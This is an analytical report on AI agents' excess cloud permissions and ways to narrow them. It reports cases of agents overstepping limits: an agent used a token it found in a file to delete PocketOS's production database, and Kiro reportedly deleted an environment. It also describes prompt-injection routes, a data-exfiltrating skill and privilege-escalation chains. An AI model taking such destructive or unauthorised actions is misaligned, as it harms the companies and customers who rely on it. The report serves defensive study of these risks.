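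AWS advises that an execution role have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the resource it belongs to. The same test applies to the interpreters, with the agent as the user. The two low-privilege interpreters pass because the agent can already read the invoice bucket. The broad one fails, and the company could have found this by comparing that interpreter's role with the agent's. The comparison has to include access gained by assuming another role, because the broad interpreter's role reaches the production services only that way.

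### Tools for finding routes

AWS's policy simulator tests one action for one principal in one account at a time, so it can confirm a single entry in the direct-reach calculation but cannot find a chain of permissions. *SkyEye* (2025) describes a similar gap in CloudFox, an open-source tool. CloudFox can show that a user may assume one role and that this role may create a function with a more powerful role, but a person has to work out that the user can therefore reach the more powerful role.

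SpecterOps automates both parts of this work. AWSHound calculates each principal's effective permissions, applying all the ceilings, and draws an edge only if the action is allowed. BloodHound, an established program for finding routes through large graphs, then searches the result. The graph can contain 156 kinds of edge, of which the search follows 36. For instance, the graph records that a role's trust policy names the agent, but the search follows that link only if the agent also has permission to assume the role. In an organisation with over 500 accounts, AWSHound produced a graph of about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in roughly 15 minutes of processing.

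NCC Group's Principal Mapper follows chains in which one principal can obtain another's credentials, and it takes service control policies into account. Cartography collects relationships from more than 30 platforms, so it can link a cloud account to systems outside it. But SpecterOps points out that Cartography records those relationships without checking whether the permissions allow the action. A reviewer still has to evaluate the policies along any route it finds.

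A clean result from any of these tools is weak evidence that a role can't gain more permissions. Hu and Khurshid sorted the ways of gaining permissions into five categories and found that none of the four earlier detectors they examined fully covered any of them. Principal Mapper missed three entirely, including running code under another identity, which is the route through a code interpreter. They report that their own detector found every escalation the existing tools missed, including those in two real company configurations where the routes took five or more steps and every other tool failed. However, most of the test cases were synthetic. A language model wrote the configurations for 500 of the 533, and the researchers checked them by hand. The comparison also predates AWSHound, so it doesn't show whether their detector would outperform it.

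An outside assessor often can't see a company's full configuration, because the company may not want to hand it over. Hu and Khurshid built a second detector for this case. The company chooses which identities to disclose, and the detector generates one question at a time, such as whether a particular role has a particular permission. The company may decline to answer. Any route the detector reports is real, because it relies only on confirmed permissions. If it finds nothing, a route may still exist in the part the company withheld.

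AWSHound doesn't yet collect data from Amazon Bedrock, the product family that includes AgentCore, though SpecterOps plans to add it. This is a serious gap for the invoice agent, which can reach 44 of its 52 resources through one of the interpreters. The company running the agent would have to enter the interpreters and their roles by hand.

### Permissions that become harmful together

The simple search follows one edge at a time, so it misses steps that need several permissions at once. SpecterOps gives the example of the permissions to create a role, attach a policy to a role and assume a role. Each is of limited use on its own unless a suitable role already exists. A principal with all three can create a role that trusts it, attach an administrator policy and assume the role, which gives it control of the account.

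*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives a shorter combination. A user who can pass roles and launch virtual machines can start a machine with a more powerful role than the user's own. The paper represents such cases with a hypergraph, in which one edge can start from several nodes. The search changes only slightly. Each rule lists the permissions it needs and what they give together, and the program keeps going through the rules until a full pass adds nothing new:

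if needs ⊆ held, then held := held ∪ gives.

Combinations like these appear in ordinary setup instructions. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, a guide to an older toolkit for deploying agents, lists a developer policy that allows creating roles, writing policies for those roles and passing roles to services. The developer policy restricts what the roles can be named but not what permissions the developer can give them. Unless a permission ceiling prevents it, a developer with this policy could create a role with an allowed name and administrator permissions, then deploy an agent under it. A coding assistant running with the developer's credentials could do the same.

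Other combinations can cause harm without appearing in the count, because they don't open any new resource. Suppose the invoice agent can, reasonably, read the ledger, which contains suppliers' bank details, and send email to answer suppliers' questions. A supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice, and the agent might respond by emailing other suppliers' bank details to that supplier. The harm comes from data flowing between two resources the agent could already reach.

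Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files, tickets and code can combine data and take actions that nobody approved as a whole, even if each connection looks low-risk. It recommends analysing an agent's permissions together. Read-only access does not remove the problem, because anything an agent can read may also leak through the text it produces, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* observes.

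Splitting permissions between two agents helps only if the agents cannot work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden goal alone, can reach it together when some step requires a capability from each. The proof shows that this is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens. In the invoice example, one agent could read the ledger and another could send email. If the first can pass text to the second, the bank details can still get out, even though neither agent has both permissions. The paper also shows that planning with a given set of capabilities takes polynomial time, but deciding which sets are minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. A company can avoid the hard problem by choosing a few dangerous combinations in advance and checking for those.

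The company can label each permission in the agent's total reach by what it lets the agent do: take in text from outsiders, read private data, send data out, or change important records. It can then look for risky combinations. After all the cuts, the invoice agent has only four resources left, but it still reads invoices from outsiders and private data from the ledger. If its remaining interpreter can open network connections, the agent can also send data out. The company should close that connection, even though the agent will still have four resources.

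A count treats all resources alike, so a bucket of old newsletters adds as much to the total as a payments service. The labels also correct for this. Defining effective authority by operations and resources is better than a count, because it distinguishes reading a production service from writing to it. It still doesn't measure how much damage a write could do, so someone who knows the service has to judge that.

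### What the search misses

The search can only follow edges that are in the graph, so it most obviously misses a credential in a file that nobody listed, like the token in the PocketOS case. Attack-path tools don't find these credentials either. AWSHound, for example, does not collect function code, function environment variables, stored parameter values or virtual machine start-up scripts, all places where developers may leave keys. The company needs a separate scan for secrets in everything the agent can read, and should add an edge for every working key the scan finds.

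A graph built from policies is also accurate only if each service enforces them correctly. A flaw that lets code escape from an interpreter's sandbox would create an edge that isn't in any policy. Some routes exist by design and are just as hard to spot. On Vertex AI, Shparaga and Hasson found that a role with "Viewer" in its name gave access to a root shell on certain machines, and Google replied that the service was working as intended. Someone has to test what a permission does in practice before the graph can include such an edge.

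Cloud policies don't cover permissions inside other companies' applications. The search counts the payments service as one resource, but the key might let the agent only look up a payment's status, or it might let the agent pay any supplier any amount. The company has to check the key's settings in the payments service itself. It has to do the same for a code repository or customer database run by an outside company, where a single key may cover thousands of records and projects.

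AWSHound may also wrongly report a route through a machine that the agent can't contact, because it doesn't model network rules. Testing the route in a copy of the environment can show whether it works before the company puts effort into removing it. The company should not assume that a network rule blocking the route will stay in place, since the team that manages the network may not know that the agent's isolation depends on it.

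## What deployed agents have been found able to reach

The invoice agent's 52 resources are invented, but researchers have found real agents with far more access than their work requires. In two studies from 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the excess came from a cloud provider's default settings. A developer could therefore give an agent too much access just by following the quickest route to a working one.

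### Default roles on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

With one launch command, AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore creates a runtime for the agent, a memory store, a repository for its container image (the packaged program and its files) and an execution role. Unit 42 deployed a test agent this way and found that the policy attached to its role used a wildcard for four kinds of resource instead of naming the agent's own resources.

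| Resource | What the role let the agent do throughout the account | What this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Container images | Download them | The code and configuration of other agents and of unrelated programs |
| Agent memory | Read and write records | Other agents' conversations with their users |
| Code interpreters | Run code in them | Whatever each interpreter's own role can reach |
| Agent runtimes | Invoke them | Whatever the other agents will do on request |

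These permissions were more dangerous in combination. A request to read another agent's memory has to include that memory store's identifier, which is hard to guess because it ends in random characters. But Unit 42 downloaded another agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside it. An attacker with the identifier could copy that agent's conversation history or plant false records in it. A scan for secrets could easily miss the identifier, since it is a name and not a credential. A search of the reach graph would still show the memory as reachable, because it checks whether the policies allow the request, not whether the agent knows the identifier.

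The wildcard on code interpreters is like the invoice agent's access to its one broad interpreter, but covers every interpreter in the account. An attacker who controlled an agent could list them all and run code in the one with the most powerful role. The wildcard also covers interpreters created later. If another team added a powerful one next month, the invoice agent's reach would grow, but comparing its role before and after would show no change.

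If a company deployed ten agents with these default roles, an attacker who took over any one of them could access the code and memory of the other nine. So the company would have to protect an agent that answers questions about the canteen menu as carefully as one that handles payroll.

Unit 42 assumes an attacker already controls the agent and doesn't estimate how hard that is to achieve. Its screenshots show the image download and the discovery of the identifier. It infers access to the memory, the interpreters and the other agents from what the policy allows. The policy is good evidence in an account with no other limits, but a permission ceiling or an organisation-wide policy could block some of these routes.

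Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS in November 2025. AWS agreed that the generated roles do not follow least privilege and said they "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are meant for development and testing. Unit 42 doesn't report any change to the roles. The risk therefore depends on how many test roles end up in production. Unit 42 gives no figures for this, but it could easily happen because an agent works just as well with too many permissions as with the right ones.

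### The default identity on Google's Vertex AI

Unit 42's *Double Agents* examines Agent Engine, the part of Google's Vertex AI platform that runs agents. The excess permissions came with the identity that Google assigned by default. This was a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can use a customer's resources. Google provides one per project for each product, which suggests that agents in the same project share it unless the customer chooses another identity. As with any shared service account, it would then be hard to tell from a log which agent did what.

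The researchers built a malicious agent with a tool that requested credentials from the machine's metadata endpoint. The response included the service agent's access token, which they used to act as the service agent. A company could expose its own service agent's token in the same way if it installed an agent from an untrustworthy developer, or if an attacker got one of its ordinary agents to make the same request.

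With the token, the researchers could list and read all the Cloud Storage buckets in the customer's project. If the invoice agent ran under this identity in a project with 40 buckets, it could read all 40 directly. On AWS, the agent had such broad access only through a badly configured interpreter.

The researchers could also use the token to open private Google repositories that ordinary customer accounts could not, which held the container images that Vertex AI runs on, and to see other images they had not known about. They could read the storage buckets in the tenant project, a Google-managed project dedicated to that one deployment. A file there mentioned a restricted internal Google bucket, but the token did not let them into it. Google confirmed that separate controls prevent the service agent from changing production images, so an attacker could not have used this route to tamper with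 the software that other customers run.

Unit 42 also found that the token's scopes extended to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. By default, the token gave the agent no access to those services, because the service agent had no permissions for the customer's email, calendars or documents. Unit 42 still regards the broad scopes as a weakness, because customers could not edit them. If an administrator later granted the missing permissions, the scopes would not block access.

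Shparaga and Hasson, working for the security company XM Cyber, found that a user with very few permissions could take over the same kind of account, a powerful service agent on Vertex AI. A broad default identity is therefore a risk even if the agent using it behaves well, because someone inside the company may be able to take over that identity.

After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. Google also changed the deployment process, and Unit 42 cautions that the test code it published may no longer work. Google advises customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 doesn't report that Google reduced the default permissions. So on both platforms, the main remedy is a custom role that the customer has to write.

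### How many published skills overstep the task

Neither study shows how common excess access is. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a count, but for agent skills rather than roles. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a request matches the skill's description. Many people publish skills on public marketplaces for others to install.

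One published skill, "deep-work", is described as recording periods of concentrated work on the user's own computer and charting them. It also contains instructions for the agent to respond to a request for last week's chart by sending the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer, its network settings and the user's command history.

Most cases are less blatant, and the same action may be fine for one request and excessive for another. Wu and colleagues therefore judge each action a against a particular request p:

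over-privileged(a, p) ⇔ sensitive(a) ∧ (¬authorised(a, p) ∨ unnecessary(a, p))

Sensitive actions include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. A sensitive action is over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it or if the agent can complete the task without it. Suppose a skill for the invoice agent matches an invoice and then copies the ledger entry to an outside reporting service. The copying is over-privileged if the clerk only asked for a match, but not if she asked for an updated report on that service.

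SkillScope, the program that applies this test, first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts. A language model then picks out sensitive actions that may not fit the skill's stated purpose and writes user requests that should trigger them. For each request, the program runs the skill twice in a sandbox, once as published and once with the suspect action removed. A model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

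Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and unavailable packages. The first screening found suspect actions in 8,328 of these, and test runs confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the 68,312. In 5,092 of the confirmed cases, the problem was only in the written instructions, so a reviewer who checked just the scripts would have missed it.

The program also confirmed over-privilege in 7,033 (42%) of the 16,743 requests it generated. These requests were written specifically to trigger suspect actions, so the 42% is not an estimate of how often ordinary requests go wrong.

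In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, the program found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the 100 harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,700 harmless skills across the marketplaces, more than half of the 6,590 skills it reported. But when the researchers checked 300 of the reported skills by hand, they estimated that about 94% of the reports were correct. The most likely explanation is that the harmless skills in the test were harder to classify than average, since the researchers had deliberately sampled a range of categories and operations. The hand check is better evidence for the count because it used skills the program had reported, though it doesn't measure how many over-privileged skills the program missed.

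Even an accurate count of skills wouldn't show how many deployed agents have too much access. Some of these skills may have thousands of users and others none. A skill also acts with the permissions of the agent that loads it, so an instruction to send a report to Telegram fails if the agent can't connect to Telegram. An agent with only harmless skills may still have a role that gives it access to the whole account. The count doesn't measure harm either, because a skill that runs one pointless command counts the same as one that leaks a password.

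Wu and colleagues also tried to repair the 95 over-privileged skills their program had found in the labelled set. They rewrote each skill so that a flagged action would run only when the request called for it. Across the test requests, this reduced over-privileged actions from 472 to 54, and the agent could still complete all 249 legitimate tasks. When they deleted the flagged actions instead, it could complete only 144, so many of those actions had a proper use. Thirteen of the repaired skills still produced over-privileged actions, partly because the agent sometimes overlooked the added restriction among the other instructions.

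### Damage through found and inherited credentials

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token from a file unrelated to its task. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, explains that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting provider. Nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could also delete storage volumes, and Crane says they would never have stored it if they had. The agent deleted the volume with a single request, and Railway did not require confirmation. This also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping car rental firms reconstruct their bookings from other records.

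Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that the deletion took effect immediately. He also reports that, since Crane wrote, Railway has recovered all the data.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether customers can restrict Railway's tokens. Crane says every token carries full authority and that customers cannot limit one to an operation, an environment or a resource. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered narrower tokens, including one for a single project that customers can limit to one environment, such as staging. PocketOS had the broadest type, which covers everything in an account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process did not make the choice clear.

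Abdelwahab's list supports him on environments, but Crane has a point about operations. The narrower tokens on the list are limited in where they work but not in what they can do there, except for OAuth access for outside applications, where the user grants specific permissions. If PocketOS needed to manage domains in production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production database. A staging-only token would have prevented the loss, provided the agent couldn't find a broader one.

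Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its API, as it already did for dashboard deletions. An agent with the same token could still delete the same volume, but the customer would have two days to undo it. The delay is useful even where a company has narrowed every role, because an agent can also delete the wrong thing with permissions it needs.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed it would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to an action, but the evidence for the deletion itself doesn't depend on that explanation, since Crane and Railway both published the same deletion request.

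The Amazon outage linked to Kiro, the company's own coding agent, is harder to establish. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people, who described a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Another summary of the reporting, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to make changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

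In a public statement, Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption. It blames a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, but it does not say what Kiro did. It describes the interruption as brief and limited to one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also denies that a second event reported by the Financial Times affected AWS. Since the interruption, Amazon has made peer review mandatory for production access.

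In both accounts, the role allowed more than anyone intended. Amazon calls the cause user error, and it is right that a person or an ordinary script could have done the same damage with that role. But if the Financial Times's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and a person with the same permissions might not have. A separate role for Kiro, without permission to delete the environment, would have prevented the reported deletion in either case.

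### Demonstrations, counts and incidents

A single successful test by Unit 42 is enough to show what an agent could reach in a particular configuration at the time, and a company with the same configuration should assume that its own agents are exposed. The tests don't show how many companies keep the default settings, and their results may go out of date when a provider changes its service. Palo Alto Networks also sells products for finding excess permissions, which gives it a reason to publicise alarming results. In the AgentCore case, at least, AWS agreed that the roles were too broad.

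Reports of a demonstration can easily be mistaken for reports of an attack. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, says the flaw "enabled unauthorized access to sensitive customer data". But Unit 42 describes access that its own researchers obtained in a controlled test, and doesn't report that any customer lost data.

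A count shows how often something goes wrong only if it includes the cases where nothing did. Wu and colleagues examined all the valid skills they collected, so their 9.6% is a rate for published skills. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from another security company, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Those cases are enough to show that PocketOS was not an isolated incident, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble.

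Incidents can show that excess access causes real losses, and they reveal routes an experimenter might not think of, such as a forgotten token for managing web domains. But only some incidents become public, and the companies involved have reasons to blame each other or their own staff. The PocketOS case is the stronger of the two because the customer and the hosting provider agree on the token, the request and the deletion.

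None of these sources examines a representative sample of the roles that companies give their agents. A representative survey would choose companies at random, calculate everything each agent can reach and compare that with what the agent used over several weeks. Without one, it is impossible to say what share of deployed agents have too much access, or how large the excess typically is. The large cloud providers are probably best placed to run one, since they already hold their customers' access policies and many of the request logs.

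## Narrowing the role to the task

The company cut its invoice agent's reach from 52 resources to four by removing permissions the agent plainly didn't need. But on every run, the role covers all the invoices and the whole ledger, while the task involves one invoice and one ledger entry. A company can narrow a role further in five ways. The first three mostly use settings that cloud platforms already offer, so it makes sense to start there. The other two, temporary elevation and per-task permissions, need software that makes decisions while the agent works.

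### A ceiling on the role

Suppose the company sets a permission ceiling that allows the agent only to read invoices and to read and update the ledger. If an administrator, during a backlog, gives the agent's role permission to approve payments, the agent still cannot approve them. This works best when different people control the ceiling and the role, since an administrator in a hurry could otherwise raise both.

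The ceiling has to be wide enough for every task in the job, so it can't distinguish between them.

### Trimming from logged use

The company can also compare the role with the log and remove any permission the agent hasn't used for, say, 90 days. This often removes a lot. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specifically about AI agents.

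The log omits rare but necessary operations. If the invoice agent reads last year's archive only when the accounts close in December, a review in September will remove its permission to read the archive. The agent then fails in the busiest week of the year, and someone may restore the old broad role to get it working. Reviewing a longer period of logs helps, but an agent deployed last month doesn't have a year of them.

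The log may also show the agent doing more than it had to. If the agent sends every blurred scan to an outside text-recognition service, although the company has clean copies on file, the log will make that permission look necessary. Drift causes the same problem, because an agent that has started changing amounts in the ledger will have a record of regularly using its permission to do so. The company should therefore base the narrower role on runs that someone has checked, and ask the people who know the work about year-end and other exceptions.

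### Separate roles for reading and writing

A single credential often allows both reading and writing. For example, a coding agent that connects to GitHub with an older type of token may have about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. An attacker reportedly exploited this unneeded access by planting an instruction in a public repository, which led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this, but the agent couldn't use that token to fix a bug.

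The invoice agent could use one role to read the supplier's text and search the ledger, and another to mark the entry. An instruction hidden in the invoice then couldn't make the agent change the ledger while it was using the reading role. That role would still expose suppliers' bank details, and the split would add little protection if the agent could switch to the writing role at any time.

Agents often choose a higher-privilege tool when a lower-privilege one would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, whose scenarios each offer tools with lower and higher privileges for the same task. Human reviewers discarded scenarios where the lower-privilege tools couldn't do the job. The benchmark records whether the agent picks a high-privilege tool immediately or turns to one too soon after another tool fails. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent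 Planning*, six of the 11 models tested made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of the 544 scenarios.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. Adding each tool's privilege class and cost to its description reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so the models were evidently responding to the content. The best configuration, which also included an instruction to prefer low privileges, completed 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. In the rest, it used a risky tool or didn't finish the task. Labels are easy to add and worth adding, but the company still has to withhold the writing role until the agent needs it.

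The benchmark's reviewers also discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more privilege. Real choices are often less clear. The invoice agent might have to choose between searching the whole ledger and sending one scan to an outside company, and neither clearly requires less privilege.

### Temporary elevation

Temporary elevation means giving the agent a permission for a limited time and then withdrawing it. Commercial products already do this for administrators, and GitHub can issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a more elaborate version for agents. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows others from a larger set its owner has approved. Each loan expires, after 60 minutes for reading or 20 for writing in the paper's example. Until then it uses up a budget that refills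 slowly, at a rate of

cost per minute = s × Σ hw.

The sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight w might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The surcharge h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a combination that the company forbids. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends data out or changes something. A session with one of the three has s = 1.5, and a session with two has s = 3. The system refuses to add the third element, whatever the budget.

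Suppose a coding agent has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input. Borrowing permission to read public code then uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units of its budget a minute. If it also borrows permission to write to the public repository, the two together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Reading for six minutes and then holding both permissions for another six uses 93 units, including a small added amount. Borrowing both at the start for 20 minutes uses 240. The agent sees these rates in advance and can return a permission early to save budget.

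In a simulated attack, a planted instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another. The rising cost stops it at eight, each on loan for 11 to 18 minutes. It can't publish their contents even after the loans expire, because the session is still marked as having read sensitive data. These numbers come from settings chosen to illustrate the idea. Nobody has built and tested the whole scheme, though the ToolPrivBench follow-up gives some support for showing agents the cost of their tools.

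Time limits do little to prevent fast damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database with one request, which a credential lent for 20 minutes would also have allowed. The proposal therefore recommends forbidding irreversible operations or requiring approval each time an agent uses one.

The ban on combinations could also stop the invoice agent from working. The agent reads text from suppliers, reads the private ledger and changes an entry, which meets all three conditions if updating an internal ledger counts as changing something. The company would have to approve an exception or divide the work between two sessions. The first session could read the invoice and extract the order number and amount. Ordinary code could check that both are valid, and the second session could use them to search and update the ledger without seeing the supplier's text.

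### Permissions predicted from the task description

Nobody could rewrite an employee's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and predict which permissions it needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 synthetic tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task has a label listing the permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. Four permissions are in the highest risk tier and count for three points each, eight count for two, and three count for one. An agent with all 15 has an exposure of

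4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31 points.

Noyan combined three controls, and the agent gets a permission only if all three allow it. The first is a fixed limit on each department's permissions. The second is a classifier, a small language model that predicts from the task description which permissions the agent needs. The third is a set of rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work needs both. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

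The main metric is the share of the 31 points that a control removes. Suppose a task needs one permission worth three points and two worth two points each. Granting exactly those permissions leaves seven points and removes 24, or 77%. If the classifier wrongly withholds one of the two-point permissions, it removes 26 points and its score rises to 84%, although the agent can no longer finish the task. A control that granted nothing would score 100%. The score is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of tasks that lack a permission they need.

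| Control | Severity-weighted exposure removed | Test tasks lacking a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 27.9% | 2 of 100 |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21 of 100 |
| Ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |
| Ceiling, classifier and rules against pairs | 84.4% | 23 of 100 |

Adding the ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points, but only by blocking permissions that two tasks needed. The rules forbidding certain pairs of permissions never applied, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair.

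These percentages use an agent with all 15 permissions as the baseline, which makes every control look good. For a company that already has ceilings, the relevant figure is 78%, the share of the remaining exposure that the classifier removed.

By Noyan's own standard, the recommended setting leaves too many tasks without a needed permission for routine use. Before the experiments, Noyan required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that, averaged across the 15 permissions, at least 90% of grants be necessary. No setting met both conditions. At the recommended setting, an average of 91.5% of grants were necessary, but 21 of the 100 test tasks lacked a needed permission. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 14% and 30%, but that whole range is above the 10% limit, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose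 model given six examples, left 11 tasks without a needed permission at the setting used for the main comparison, but only 84.2% of its grants were necessary.

Better classifiers may not prevent excess grants if the permissions themselves are too coarse. Noyan argues that permission to read the database is too coarse because it covers both harmless and sensitive records. It accounted for a quarter of the classifier's excess grants, and splitting it into one permission for each kind of record would help more than using a larger model.

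The rules against pairs of permissions are meant as a backstop if the classifier fails. Without the classifier, they reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Two of the rules removed web access from agents that could also read the database or uploaded files, even if the task involved only the web. Of the 57 tasks blocked this way, 56 didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair. A system that blocked an agent only when it tried to use both could have allowed those 56, but Noyan hasn't tested one.

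All the test tasks were legitimate and came from the same six departments as the training tasks, so the results don't show how the classifier would handle an attack or a new department. A company that wants to try the method could start with what Noyan calls observe-only mode, in which the system logs what it would have blocked without blocking anything.

Prediction is most useful for a general assistant whose tasks vary, such as one that both books travel and edits code. The invoice agent does the same job every time, so a classifier would return the same permissions on each run, and a carefully written role could include them from the start. The ledger entry the agent needs changes from run to run, but Noyan's 15 permissions can't specify which entry that is.

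### Permissions chosen for a plan

A system can wait for the agent's plan and calculate which permissions it needs, instead of predicting them from a description. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with OAuth scopes, using each service's documentation to list the calls that each scope allows. The choice of scope isn't obvious, because several scopes may allow the same call, as they do for 24 of the 37 calls in Google Calendar.

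MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. Let xᵥ be 1 if it chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and let Sᵢ be the scopes that allow call i. It then solves

minimise Σ cost(v) xᵥ, with at least one scope chosen from every Sᵢ.

By default, MiniScope weights each scope by the number of operations it allows. Suppose the invoice agent plans to search the ledger and mark an entry. One scope allows five read operations, another allows two marking operations, and a third allows all 20 ledger operations. The first two cover the plan and allow seven operations in total, so MiniScope chooses them over the third.

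MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already have, whether once, for the session or permanently. The agent receives a session token, and the user's real credentials stay with MiniScope. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes before passing it on. If an email contains an instruction to delete messages and the agent adds this to its plan, the user sees a request for permission to delete and can refuse.

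Zhu and colleagues tested the system on generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. The system added only a few percent to the running time. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models reached 70–83% optimality and open-source models 20–34%. The solver also found six over-privileged deployments among real connectors, which link assistants to outside services.

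The optimal set of scopes depends on the cost measure, and the default is crude. It would assign a lower cost to a scope that allows only supplier payments than to one that allows five harmless kinds of reading. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute another measure, so the company could give payments a high cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the optimum is unique. If two sets of scopes have the same cost, the choice between them may be arbitrary even though one is more dangerous.

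MiniScope also doesn't protect against misuse within an approved scope. If the user has approved updates to the ledger, an instruction hidden in an invoice can make the agent update the wrong entry.

### Rules on individual tool calls

To stop such an update, a system has to check the details of each call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited let developers control which tools an agent has, but didn't authorise each call by default. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, add this check through rules on a tool's name and arguments. For one invoice, the rules might be:

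```
allow search_ledger  if order = 4471
allow update_entry   if entry = 88213 and field = "matched"
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The second rule would therefore stop the agent from changing an amount, even though the company's role covers the whole entry. Such rules are much harder to write for a tool that runs code, because the whole program is passed as a single argument.

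Writing these rules by hand for every invoice would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. For example, it can add the entry number only after the agent has found the entry. Text planted by an attacker might mislead this model too, so Progent uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, to compare each revision with the current rules. A revision takes effect automatically if it allows no calls that the current rules block. Otherwise, it needs approval. On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

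Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, now an old model, on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. With the more recent Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so the gain in percentage points is smaller for models that already resist attacks well.

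In the main tests, Progent simulated a careless user by automatically approving every request to widen the rules. The solver's guarantee therefore gave no protection, and the results measure only how well the model-written rules worked when Progent enforced them. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. But Shi and colleagues warn that a user who approves the wrong expansion or gives an ambiguous task can still leave the agent with too much access.

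### Leaving the decision to users

MiniScope and Progent both rely on people to refuse excessive requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people do this. In the study, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

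One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases that an automated reviewer referred to them, which included all seven excessive actions. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided everything and 54% for the group with the automated reviewer. After statistical adjustment, the standing-rules group was 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points below those two groups respectively. Only the 20.1-point difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

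The standing rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left the decision for later. They later individually approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Part of that gap may arise because people who had chosen "never" were no longer asked. But the standing-rules group's overall blocking rate includes those automatic refusals and was still the lowest of the three.

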